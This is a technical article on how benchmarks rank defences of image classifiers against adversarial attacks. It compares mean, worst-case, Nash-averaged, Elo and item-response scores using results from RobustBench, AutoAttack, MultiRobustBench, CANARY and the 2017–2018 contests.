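The winner, TSAIL's learned denoiser, mislabelled 88% of the images from one attack. Rafael Moraes's defence placed 24th, but its lowest accuracy against any single attack was higher than that of every other defence. That lowest accuracy was 41.7 percentage points above the winner's, while its mean accuracy was 8.1 points below.

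TSAIL's worst result barely affects its mean because the defence faced so many other attacks. It lost 33,956 points in total, 4,408 of them to that one attack. Without that attack, its mean would have been 95.9% instead of 95.3%. Kurakin and colleagues do not report per-image worst-case accuracy, but TSAIL's cannot be above 11.8%, its accuracy against that attack.

The attacks show a similar pattern. TSAIL also won the untargeted track, causing errors on 78.2% of images on average, but on only 13.6% against the defence that resisted it best. The runner-up, Sangxia, averaged 77.7% and never fell below 34.1%, the highest minimum of any untargeted attack. An attacker who did not know which defence was in use would probably have preferred Sangxia's program. The best targeted attack, again TSAIL's, produced the intended label on 40.2% of images on average, but every targeted attack failed completely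 against at least one defence.

### What kind of attacker does each score assume?

Carlini argues in his critique of the DEEPSEC benchmark that security, unlike ordinary fault tolerance, requires worst-case analysis. Random faults fall on strong and weak points alike, but an attacker can look for the weak ones. An attacker who found one attack that defeats TSAIL's denoiser would have no reason to use the other 144.

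Croce and colleagues make the same distinction in RobustBench. Their leaderboard covers both attacks and natural corruptions, such as blur. For corruptions, they average over types and severities, because nobody is choosing the corruption to fool the classifier.

A mean can also suit human attackers if they don't always choose the strongest attack. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines one error measure for a defender who knows how often attackers use each attack, and another that takes the maximum error over all attacks. The unweighted row mean is a special case of the first, in which every attack is equally common.

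Suppose a website receives 100,000 altered images from people who download attack programs without knowing which one works, and the four attacks in the invented matrix are equally popular. D1 mislabels 31,500 of the images and D2 mislabels 42,500, so D1 is the better choice. If everyone then learns to use A4, D1 mislabels 90,000 and D2 only 50,000. If the other three attacks stay equally common, D1 remains better until A4 accounts for about 41% of the images. The mean is therefore useful to somebody who can observe the attackers and replace the defence quickly. It is much less useful for supporting a published claim that a defence is secure, because attackers can learn from the publication what to try.

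*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), TSAIL's own paper, argues that white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems, so defences against attackers without access are more desirable. This is a good reason to leave white-box attacks out of some matrices, but it doesn't justify averaging the remaining columns, because an attacker without access can still try several programs and keep the one that works. The attack that reduced TSAIL to 11.8% came from a contestant who had no access to the denoiser.

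### Averages across threat models

Averaging is hardest to justify when the attacks belong to different threat models. According to Carlini, a robustness of 60% in DEEPSEC would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick a norm at random (ℓ∞ with 50% probability, ℓ2 with 45% and ℓ0 with 5%) and then pick at random one of the attacks that use it. Carlini points out that no attacker would choose attacks this way.

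The average also penalises a defence for failing against attacks its designers never claimed it could resist. Mądry's PGD training on CIFAR-10 is meant to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031. An ℓ0 attack can change a few pixels by any amount, so a low score against it does not contradict the original claim. Carlini and colleagues regard comparing an ℓ∞ defence with an ℓ0 defence as meaningless.

A worst case over several norms is easier to interpret. It is called union accuracy, and it is the share of images still classified correctly whichever kind of change the attacker chooses. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) treats average robustness and robustness to the union as separate goals. The two goals can also require different training. According to *RAMP* (2024), training on the average of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks generally gives good clean accuracy but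 suboptimal union accuracy. Training on the worst of the three for each image improves union accuracy but somewhat reduces clean accuracy.

High union accuracy does not guarantee robustness to an attacker who mixes types of change. The 2019 paper combines part of the permitted rotation and shift with part of the ℓ∞ budget, and finds that a defence robust to each type separately may not be robust to the mixture. Mixtures of two ℓp changes, however, were no stronger than the union.

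### How AutoAttack fills one column

AutoAttack replaces a defence's row of results with a single worst-case score, which counts an image as correctly classified only if none of its attacks causes a misclassification. Croce and Hein chose four attacks that fail in different ways and fixed their settings so that testers would not have to tune them.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget and check their progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step and restart from the best image found so far. The two versions differ in their loss function. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident. The other uses a loss built on the difference between scores:

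$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{highest score of any wrong label} - \text{score of the true label}}{\text{highest score} - \text{third-highest score}}$$

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The ratio above stays the same because its numerator and denominator are both multiplied by 1,000. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn. One defence with a clean accuracy of 93.5% kept 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of the attack, but 0% under the targeted version.

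The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the classifier's scores, so it can still succeed against a defence that masks gradients.

Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers whose answers involve no randomness. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight.

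Averaging their separate cells would have reversed the worst-case ranking of two defences. Adversarial interpolation training classified 71.4%, 37.5%, 39.0% and 66.9% of images correctly under the four attacks, for a mean of 53.7%. Mądry's network scored 44.8%, 44.3%, 44.8% and 53.1%, for a mean of 46.7%. In the per-image worst case, interpolation training scored 36.5% and Mądry's network 44.0%. Interpolation training had the higher mean because two of the attacks worked badly on it, but an attacker could use the other two.

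### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

RobustBench runs the four attacks one after another, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. On Mądry's network, the first attack leaves about 4,475 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the second. Running the attacks this way saves computing time and gives the per-image worst case directly, but it does not fill each attack's cell in the table with a result for all 10,000 images.

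A fixed set of attacks can be a reliable test only for defences on which those attacks work properly, so Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds:

- classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, such as the rounding classifier described earlier;
- classifiers with random components, because these make gradients noisy and the same image can receive different labels on different runs;
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

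Croce and colleagues say such defences often make attacks harder to run without substantially improving robustness. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if a reliable standard test appears. The rules would exclude iyswim, the runner-up in the 2017 contest, because it defended its classifier by randomisation.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a defence that meets the rules. The k-winners-take-all defence scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, but running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced this to 7.4%. Square Attack had been much more effective than the gradient-based attacks, which is a common sign of gradient masking. RobustBench now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient-based attacks did.

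The RobustBench leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest robust accuracy from any known evaluation, and it ranks CIFAR-10 defences by the second. As of April 2026, the leading defence against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%, and its robust accuracy was 73.71% in both columns.

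The second-place entry was the same network with an added component called MeanSparse. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, apparently an improvement of 1.6 points. A version of PGD that replaces the component's unhelpful gradients with usable ones then reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy of the network without MeanSparse. Another MeanSparse entry on CIFAR-10 and one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list also beat their original networks under AutoAttack but fell behind them in the column for all known attacks.

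The two columns can also produce different winners in later work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10 and quotes its AutoAttack figure of 75.28%. The ranking changes more for a defence based on neural differential equations, which would be fifth by AutoAttack at 71.28% but is 16th at 64.20%. Images transferred from the network it was built on fooled it more often than AutoAttack alone did, which is another sign of masking.

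Bunzel counts 186 defended models on four RobustBench lists, with these averages:

| List | Models | Mean AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7 |

The leaderboard seems to have changed little recently. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson's network first in June 2026, and no dated entry on the main CIFAR-10 list is later than 2024. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public software, recorded in August 2025 that the project's code had last changed on 31 March. The leaderboard may therefore be missing better defences.

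RobustBench's score takes the worst result over attacks but averages over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. Croce and colleagues found large differences between classes, and accuracy on pictures of deer fell especially far under ℓ∞ attacks. Someone who needs a classifier to recognise deer would want the score for that class as well as the average.

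### MultiRobustBench

RobustBench keeps a separate list for each threat model. Dai and colleagues instead combine nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, in one benchmark. Their CIFAR-10 matrix has 2,880 cells, one for each pairing of 16 defences with 180 attacks.

Three attack types use the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. A fourth shifts colours, a fifth moves pixels slightly, and a sixth, the elastic attack, distorts the picture. Two more alter the picture through JPEG compression. The last limits changes by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a person.

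Raw accuracies across such different attacks are hard to combine, because some attacks are much harder to resist than others. Dai and colleagues therefore divide each cell by the accuracy of a specialist, a small network trained against that one attack at that strength. They call the result a competitiveness ratio. If a defence has an accuracy of 30% where the specialist has 40%, its ratio is 75. If the specialist has 90%, the ratio is 33. The average and worst-case scores are

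$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{P \in K} \frac{\text{acc}(h, P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P \in K} \frac{\text{acc}(h, P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

where h is the defence, K the set of 180 attacks and acc* the specialist's accuracy. The specialist only approximates the best possible result, so a larger network can score above 100 on some attacks.

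Dividing by the specialist's accuracy answers part of Carlini's objection, since a defence no longer loses points just because an attack is hard for every defence. His main complaint still applies to the average, which measures how well a defence does against an attacker who picks one of 180 attacks at random.

The best average score was 67.76, for a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with extra data. The best worst-case score was 3.30. A specialist cannot be more than 100% accurate, so the defence with that score labelled at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, whereas random guessing among the ten classes would get 10%.

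The top three defences by worst case, at 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, ranked fourth to sixth by average. They also had the lowest clean accuracies of the 16, at about 72%, compared with 88.9% for the leader by average. Because their worst-case scores are all so close to zero, the order of the three is weak evidence of which would be safer to use.

A single type of attack can also determine the worst-case score. When Dai and colleagues trained networks for longer against LPIPS attacks, the average score generally rose and the worst-case score fell. For each attack type separately, the worst-case score improved for eight of the nine types and worsened only for elastic attacks. Someone reading only one of the two overall scores would have missed either the gains or the growing weakness to elastic attacks. Extra training data raised the average to 69.14, above every defence on the leaderboard, and left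 the worst case about the same.

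## How does the choice of opponents change the ranking?

A defence's mean depends on which attacks the tester includes. Suppose somebody adds two copies of A1 to the invented matrix, perhaps under new names. D2's mean rises from 57.5 to 59.0 and D3's from 56.5 to 61.7, so D3 overtakes D2 although neither defence has changed. One copy would have been enough, because D3 scores ten points more than D2 under A1 and its original mean was only one point lower.

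With suitable copies, any of the three defences can come first:

| Attacks in the matrix | Mean of D1 | Mean of D2 | Mean of D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 68.5 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| The same, plus two copies of A1 | 75.7 | 59.0 | 61.7 |
| The same, plus two copies of A4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 57.7 |
| The same, plus one copy of A2 and two of A4 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 53.7 |

Adding even an inexact copy of a test can change the ranking. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), a paper on scoring machine-learning systems in general, gives an example in which three systems average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task reverses their order.

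Real benchmarks contain many near copies of the same attack. In *CANARY*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 15 ImageNet classifiers with 12 white-box and 12 black-box attacks. Eleven of these 24 attacks are FGSM or variants of it, partly because four methods appear at two perturbation budgets each. Six of the variants, all run at a budget of 1/255, have average misclassification rates between 93.8% and 97.2%. A plain average over all 24 attacks would give the FGSM family 46% of the weight.

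Copies of an attack don't affect the worst-cell score or the per-image worst case, since repeating a number doesn't change the minimum. But adding or dropping a strong attack can change both. Without A4, the worst cells are 86, 58 and 30, and D1 goes from last to first. Without A2, they are 10, 50 and 60, and D3 is first. Leaving out an attack can move a mean in either direction, but it can only raise a worst-case score, so a benchmark with too few attacks makes defences look too strong.

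### Can one attack stand in for several?

If attacks fell into clear families, a benchmark could keep one from each, which would remove near copies and save computing time. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, looked for such families among 12 attacks. They ran them in 222 configurations on the first 100 images of CIFAR-10, against a small convolutional network and a larger one, ResNet50.

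They measured the change to every altered image in 12 ways, using the four usual norms and eight measures of image quality, which can account for where the changed pixels are. They also recorded whether the image fooled the classifier and whether two detectors, MagNet and Feature Squeezing, flagged it as an attack.

They then compared the attacks in three ways. First, they sorted the images into clusters by the 12 measures and checked whether two attacks' images fell into the same clusters. Second, they trained a program on one attack's images to predict, from the measures alone, whether another attack's images would fool the classifier. Third, they trained a program in the same way to predict whether the other attack's images would be detected, and scored its predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing.

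Few attacks were grouped together in all three. The closest pair was the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which both search using only the classifier's final label. A program trained on one predicted detection of the other with coefficients of 0.70 and 0.64 on the small network, but only 0.23 and 0.41 on ResNet50. FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, showed the opposite pattern, with coefficients of 0.004 and 0.12 on the small network and 0.50 and 0.60 on ResNet50. How similar two attacks appear can therefore depend on the network.

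Puccetti and colleagues conclude that essentially any reduction of the attack set can compromise an evaluation. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they never scored the same group of defences with both the full set and a reduced one, so they did not observe a ranking change. They also found no families with these 12 measures, but other measures might find some.

The attacks' settings make the comparison harder to interpret. PGD and BIM are nearly identical algorithms, but MagNet flagged 99% of PGD's images and 63% of BIM's, possibly because PGD ran with ε up to 10 and BIM with at most 0.1. The appendix also lists 279 configurations instead of 222, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

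The advice is still sensible for a worst-case score, because keeping a near copy only adds computing time, while dropping an attack that looked redundant could hide a failure. If the score is a mean, keeping every attack brings back the problem of copies.

### Letting the attacker choose the weights

One solution is to keep every attack but weight them unequally, using the weights a clever attacker would choose. These weights can be found with game theory, by treating the matrix as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The defender picks a row and the attacker picks a column, neither seeing the other's choice. The defender wants the number in the chosen cell to be high, and the attacker wants it to be low.

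Both sides may choose at random. If x lists the defender's probabilities, y the attacker's, and S is the matrix, the value of the game is

$$v = \max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} S\, y$$

At the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own probabilities.

In the invented matrix, only defences D2 and D3 and attacks A2 and A4 matter. D2 scores 60 against A2 and 50 against A4, while D3 scores 30 and 60. If the defender plays D2 with probability p and D3 otherwise, the expected accuracy is 60p + 30(1 − p) against A2 and 50p + 60(1 − p) against A4. The two are equal, at 52.5, when p = 3/4. The same calculation for the attacker gives probabilities of 1/4 for A2 and 3/4 for A4, against which D2 and D3 each score 52.5.

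Neither side gains by switching to an attack or defence outside its mixture. A1 and A3 would let the defender's mixture score 64.5 and 59.5, which is better for the defender than the 52.5 it scores against the attacker's mixture. When each defence's scores are weighted by the attacker's probabilities, D1  's average is only 29.5 and the other two defences average 52.5 each, so D1 ranks last despite having the highest plain mean.

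The value of 52.5 is higher than the best worst-cell score, D2's 50, because it assumes that the attacker has to guess which defence is running. That assumption fits a replay matrix but not a direct run, where the attacker must know the defence before altering an image. An attacker who had to guess would make images for D2 and hope that they transfer to D3, or search for images that fool both, and a matrix of direct runs contains neither result.

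The assumption also matters for D3, which ties with D2 even though an attacker who knows that D3 is running can use A2 to limit its score to 30.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues turned this idea into a general scoring method, Nash averaging. They wrote about "agents" and "tasks", which here are defences and attacks. Their construction differs from the plain game in that each player fields both. Player one chooses a mixture x of defences and a mixture y of attacks, player two chooses x′ and y′, and player one receives

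$$x^{\top} S\, y' \;-\; x'^{\top} S\, y$$

The payoff is the accuracy of player one's defences against player two's attacks, minus the accuracy of player two's defences against player one's attacks. Both players have the same options, so the value of the game is always zero. But the equilibrium mixtures are the same as in the plain game, because each half of the payoff is the plain game played once.

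There can be several equilibria, and Nash averaging picks the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly (the one with maximum entropy). A defence's score is then its average accuracy under the equilibrium mixture y* of attacks:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{a} y^{*}_{a} \, S_{d,a}$$

Attacks get a score in the same way, from the equilibrium mixture of defences.

Adding a copy of A4 to the invented matrix gives the attacker nothing new, since using the copy is the same as using A4. The attacker can split A4's probability of 3/4 between the two columns in any proportion, and the entropy rule gives each 3/8. The defences still score 29.5, 52.5 and 52.5. Copies of A1 don't change the scores either, as they get a weight of zero however many there are. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend including every available task and agent, with computing time as the only drawback.

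Uncertainty over which adversarial attacks to test against was one stated reason for developing Nash averaging, but the method was tested on Atari games, with 20 agents and 54 games. No published attack-defence matrix seems to use it. The closest example is the transfer game described earlier, in which Fenaux and colleagues solved for the attacker's choice of attack and source network.

Nash averaging is easy to apply by hand to a small case, such as the AutoAttack results for adversarial interpolation training and Mądry's network. In a game between these two rows, the defender always plays Mądry's network and the attacker always plays the targeted version of PGD. The Nash averages are 44.3% for Mądry's network and 37.5% for interpolation training. Mądry's network therefore ranks first, as it does by worst cell, while interpolation training ranks first by plain mean.

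### Objections to Nash averaging

Nash averaging can discard most of the data. A1 and A3 have no influence on the scores above, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may assess agents on only a few tasks, however many are available. It also objects that users cannot give an important task more weight when the method ignores copies. For example, if 90% of real attackers use A1, a tester may want A1 to count for more.

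All the defences that the defender uses at equilibrium tie for the top score, because the defender would drop any that scored lower. In the Atari test, human players tied with the best programs for this reason. Balduzzi and colleagues took the result as a sign that the collection contained too many games that suit programs. A tie is little help to someone choosing between D2 and D3.

A defence's score, unlike its mean or its worst cell, also depends on the other defences in the matrix. If the tester removes D3, the defender always plays D2, the attacker always plays A4, and D1's score falls from 29.5 to 10.

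Small changes in the data can also change a defence's overall score a lot. Suppose defence X scores 50 and 51 against two attacks and defence Y scores 10 and 49. X is better against both, so the defender always plays X and the attacker uses the first attack, which gives Y an overall score of 10. If a rerun gives X scores of 51 and 50, the attacker switches to the second attack and Y's overall score jumps to 49, although Y's own results haven't changed. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump in this way. They prove only that an equilibrium for one matrix of results remains nearly unbeatable on a slightly different one.

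Scaling matters when the columns use different units. For the Atari games, Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled each column to run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. Rescaling the invented matrix this way completely changes the solution. The attacker now mixes A2, A3 and A4, and all three defences, including D1, tie at 0.53. In the NIPS reviews of *Re-evaluating evaluation* (2018), one reviewer called normalisation an important issue that the paper had somewhat avoided. Robust accuracies already share a scale, so leaving them unscaled is safest.

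Voting methods avoid the scaling problem by using only the order of the results. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes one version, which ranks all the agents on each task and counts each ranking as a vote. In the invented matrix, D1 would beat both rivals by three votes to one even though it almost always fails against A4, because A4 counts as only one vote. This scheme therefore suits security poorly.

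*Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of a voting method called maximal lotteries, extended from votes to arbitrary scores. It also notes that a later extension to games with more than two players does not guarantee that adding copies will leave the ranking unchanged.

### Elo ratings

Chess players know a simpler way of allowing for the strength of opponents. The Elo system gives each player one number, r, and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

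$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}$$

In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated player. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula but fits all the ratings at once instead of updating them after each game. Either method can be applied to a matrix of attacks and defences by counting each altered image as a match, which the defence wins if it gives the right label.

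Ranking defences by rating gives the same order as ranking them by plain mean when the matrix is complete and every cell has the same number of images. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the fitted ratings make the predicted total of wins for each player (here, an attack or a defence) equal to its actual total. Since all the defences face the same attacks, a defence with more wins must have a higher rating. Ratings are more useful when many cells are empty, because they account for some defences having faced harder attacks than others.

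The fitted ratings can still predict individual cells very inaccurately. When fitted to the invented matrix, the model predicts accuracies under A4 of about 49% for D1, 36% for D2 and 35% for D3. The true figures are 10%, 50% and 60%. The model gives each player only one number, so the defence it rates strongest must be strongest against every attack. It therefore cannot represent D1 leading against A1 and failing against A4.

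Elo also mispredicts results in games with cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, it gives all three choices the same rating and so predicts an even match between any two, although one always beats the other. Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among two versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. The version with a value network beat the one with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

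Duplicate opponents also distort Elo ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three have equal ratings. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating by 63 points and raises B's by the same amount, because B now has two opponents that it usually beats.

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a version of Elo that gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles. On eight Go programs, it reduced the error in the predicted win rates from 0.85 to 0.35 and picked the right favourite in all three pairings above, but having several numbers per player means the players are no longer in a single order.

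### CANARY and item response theory

Sun and colleagues borrowed their scoring method from school examinations. Item response theory estimates the ability of each candidate and the properties of each question at the same time, so that a correct answer to a hard question can count for more. In a common form of the model, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

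where θ is the candidate's ability, β the question's difficulty and α its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. In CANARY, the classifiers sit the exam and the attacks supply the questions. The platform has 26 measures, including how often an attack succeeds, how confident the classifier is in its mistakes and how visible the change is, and the model merges them into one score. The estimates come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws many random samples of the unknown values and keeps those that fit the data well.

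*CANARY* lists three assumptions behind the model: all the questions measure a single underlying ability, the answers are independent of one another once that ability is accounted for, and expected scores rise with ability.

An attack-defence matrix can easily violate all three assumptions. D1's results under A4 don't fit a single ability, and its expected score there does not rise with its strength against other attacks. Near copies of an attack violate the independence assumption, because a classifier's result under one FGSM variant largely predicts its result under the next. A model that treats 11 related columns as separate evidence will understate the uncertainty in its scores.

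Discrimination creates a further problem for security. An examiner would distrust a question that the best students get wrong and the weaker ones get right, and A4 is such a question in the invented matrix. The model would tend to give A4 less weight because its results conflict with those of the other three attacks, yet A4 is the attack that D1's users most need to know about.

The 15 models in CANARY's main test were standard architectures without added defences. The table gives the ranks of five of them, where 1 is the most robust. "Errors" ranks them by misclassification rate alone, and "IRT" by the item response score.

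| Model | White-box, errors | White-box, IRT | Black-box, errors | Black-box, IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet V2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Inception V3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ViT | 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| DenseNet | 9 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| ConvNeXt | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

EfficientNet V2 and Inception V3 do well whichever attacks and scores are used. ViT, by contrast, falls from third to eleventh in the IRT ranking when black-box attacks replace white-box ones. It also falls when ranked by error rate, so IRT scoring cannot be the only cause.

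The choice of score moves some models by five places. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.78 for white-box attacks and 0.81 for black-box attacks. It isn't clear which ranking is better, because the IRT score uses both more measures and different weights, and the published ranks don't separate the two effects.

Fifteen is also a small sample for item response theory. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting an item response model, including the one that CANARY uses. The classical methods could become too slow on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. CANARY's ranks may still be right,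 but error bars would make them easier to trust.

### Scoring against the current top five

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge selected opponents through the contest itself. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) thought the 2017 contest had been too easy on defences because attackers could not query the models. In the new contest, an attack could query each model up to 1,000 times per image and see the label it returned. The models classified small photographs into 200 classes.

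The contest had no fixed perturbation budget. Attacks looked for the smallest change, in ℓ2 distance, that would fool a model. For each image s, the organisers took the smallest change found by any of the five best attacks, and a model's score was the median over all images:

$$\text{score}(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{s} \; \min_{a \in A_5} \; \| s - \hat{s}_a(m) \|_2$$

Here A₅ is the set of the current top five attacks, and ŝ is the altered image that attack a makes for model m. The model's score again uses the worst case for each image, measured as a distance, and higher is better. An attack's score was its median distance over all images and the five best models, and lower was better. If an attack failed on an image, the organisers recorded a uniform grey picture as its result.

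This design ignores weak attacks, however many people submit them, but near copies of a strong attack can still distort the ranking by taking places from other attacks. Suppose a contest on the invented matrix used the two attacks with the highest average damage, A4 and A2. The defences' worst scores against them are 10, 50 and 30. If a second team enters a copy of A4, the copy replaces A2, D3's worst score rises to 60, and D3 wins. The real contest counted only the newest entry from each team, which prevents a team from doing this alone but does not stop two teams from submitting similar attacks.

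The definition is also circular, since the best attacks are those that do well against the best models, and the best models are those that resist the best attacks. Brendel and colleagues acknowledged this and planned to avoid the problem in the final by running every attack against every model. To save computing time, the final would begin with a round on ten images. The better half of the entries would go on to a round with 20 images, and so on, until ten models and ten attacks remained for the full test on 500 secret images. An attack that broke one leading model but failed on the others would probably be eliminated early, and that model's weakness would then not count.

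Scores from different weeks of such a contest are not comparable, because a model's score can fall when somebody submits a better attack. Attacks were improving quickly at the time. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes the attack that came second in the targeted track, an improved Boundary Attack that concentrates its guesses on more promising changes. In the paper's own test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the original attack reached the target label within a set distance on 3% of the pictures after 1,000 queries, compared with 10% for the improved attack. After 15,000 queries, the figures were 33% and 85%.

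The winning defence came from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which reports about 2,000 submissions. Against the top five untargeted attacks, fooling the winner required changing the image 11.41% more, on average, than fooling the runner-up. This figure is based on the mean distance, although the organisers had planned to use the median.

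## How do the metric and the perturbation budget change the ranking?

Each robust accuracy in a matrix is measured for one perturbation budget and one norm. A defence that scores 86% at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ might score 40% at 12/255, or 5% against an attacker limited by ℓ1. Changing either the budget or the norm changes every cell and can change how the defences rank.

A tester can postpone the choice of budget by measuring distances. For each image i, the attack searches for the smallest change that makes the defence give a wrong label, and the tester records its size, dᵢ. An image that the defence mislabels without any change has a distance of zero. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of images whose distance is greater than ε:

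$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big( d_i > \varepsilon \big)$$

Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at clean accuracy and falls to zero as the budget grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes reporting the curve instead of a score at one budget.

Several common scores come from this curve. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the curve's height at that budget. The median smallest change, which the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge planned to use, is the budget at which the curve drops to 50%. The area under the curve equals the mean smallest change, because each of the N images contributes a strip of height 1/N and width dᵢ, the smallest change for that image.

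Suppose a tester measures two invented defences, G and H, on the same five images. Distances are in units of 1/255.

| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change, by image | 0, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 0, 1, 11, 12, 13 |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 80% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at 10/255 | 0% | 60% |
| Median smallest change | 9 | 11 |
| Area under the curve | 7.6 | 7.4 |

The curves for G and H cross at 9/255. G classifies four of its five images correctly until the budget reaches 9/255, and misclassifies all five by 10/255. H misclassifies one image almost immediately but still classifies three correctly until 11/255. G ranks higher at 8/255 and, narrowly, by area under the curve, while H ranks higher at 10/255 and by the median.

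### Crossings among real defences

Dong and colleagues presented their main results as curves across perturbation budgets. For attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, they counted how many images could be attacked successfully within each budget. Other attacks need a budget set in advance, so the team ran a binary search on each image for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded.

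They also plotted accuracy against the attacker's effort, with the budget fixed. They measured effort in iterations for some attacks and in queries for others, up to 20,000. They found that the order of two defences can change with effort as well as with the budget. In their view, a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations is more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after 10. That is a small advantage against an attacker who has the network, because 90 more iterations take little computation. It matters more if the attacker has to query a service whose owner limits queries.

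Mądry's PGD training and TRADES, the method that won the 2018 contest, are the main example of two defences whose ranking reverses as the perturbation budget grows. TRADES is more accurate at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255). Both budgets are well above the usual 8/255, where TRADES leads by 56.8% to 48.3% under the basic iterative method. Someone interested only in budgets of around 8/255 could ignore the reversal.

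A more important crossing is between RSE, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, and Convex, a method with provable guarantees. Under the same attack, RSE has a higher median distance than Convex (0.018 versus 0.016) but a lower accuracy at 8/255 (23.5% versus 34.3%). Their curves must therefore cross between about 4.6/255 and 8/255. Apart from ties, this is the only pair among the eight CIFAR-10 defences whose order differs between the two measures under that attack.

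Croce and colleagues object that Dong's team left out some of the best defences and attacks, and that a few of its robustness figures are higher than those in the original papers. Some of the curves may therefore be too high, which could change where two curves cross or make them appear to cross when they don't.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found larger changes within the normal range of budgets. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four training methods. KW trains on a provable bound on the loss, and the two MMR methods push the decision boundary away from the training images.

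| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| MMR plus adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| KW | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| MMR-UNIV | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. These were small networks with two convolutional layers, and the best of them kept 27% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for Mądry's much larger network under 20-step PGD. Stronger defences may not change rank as easily.

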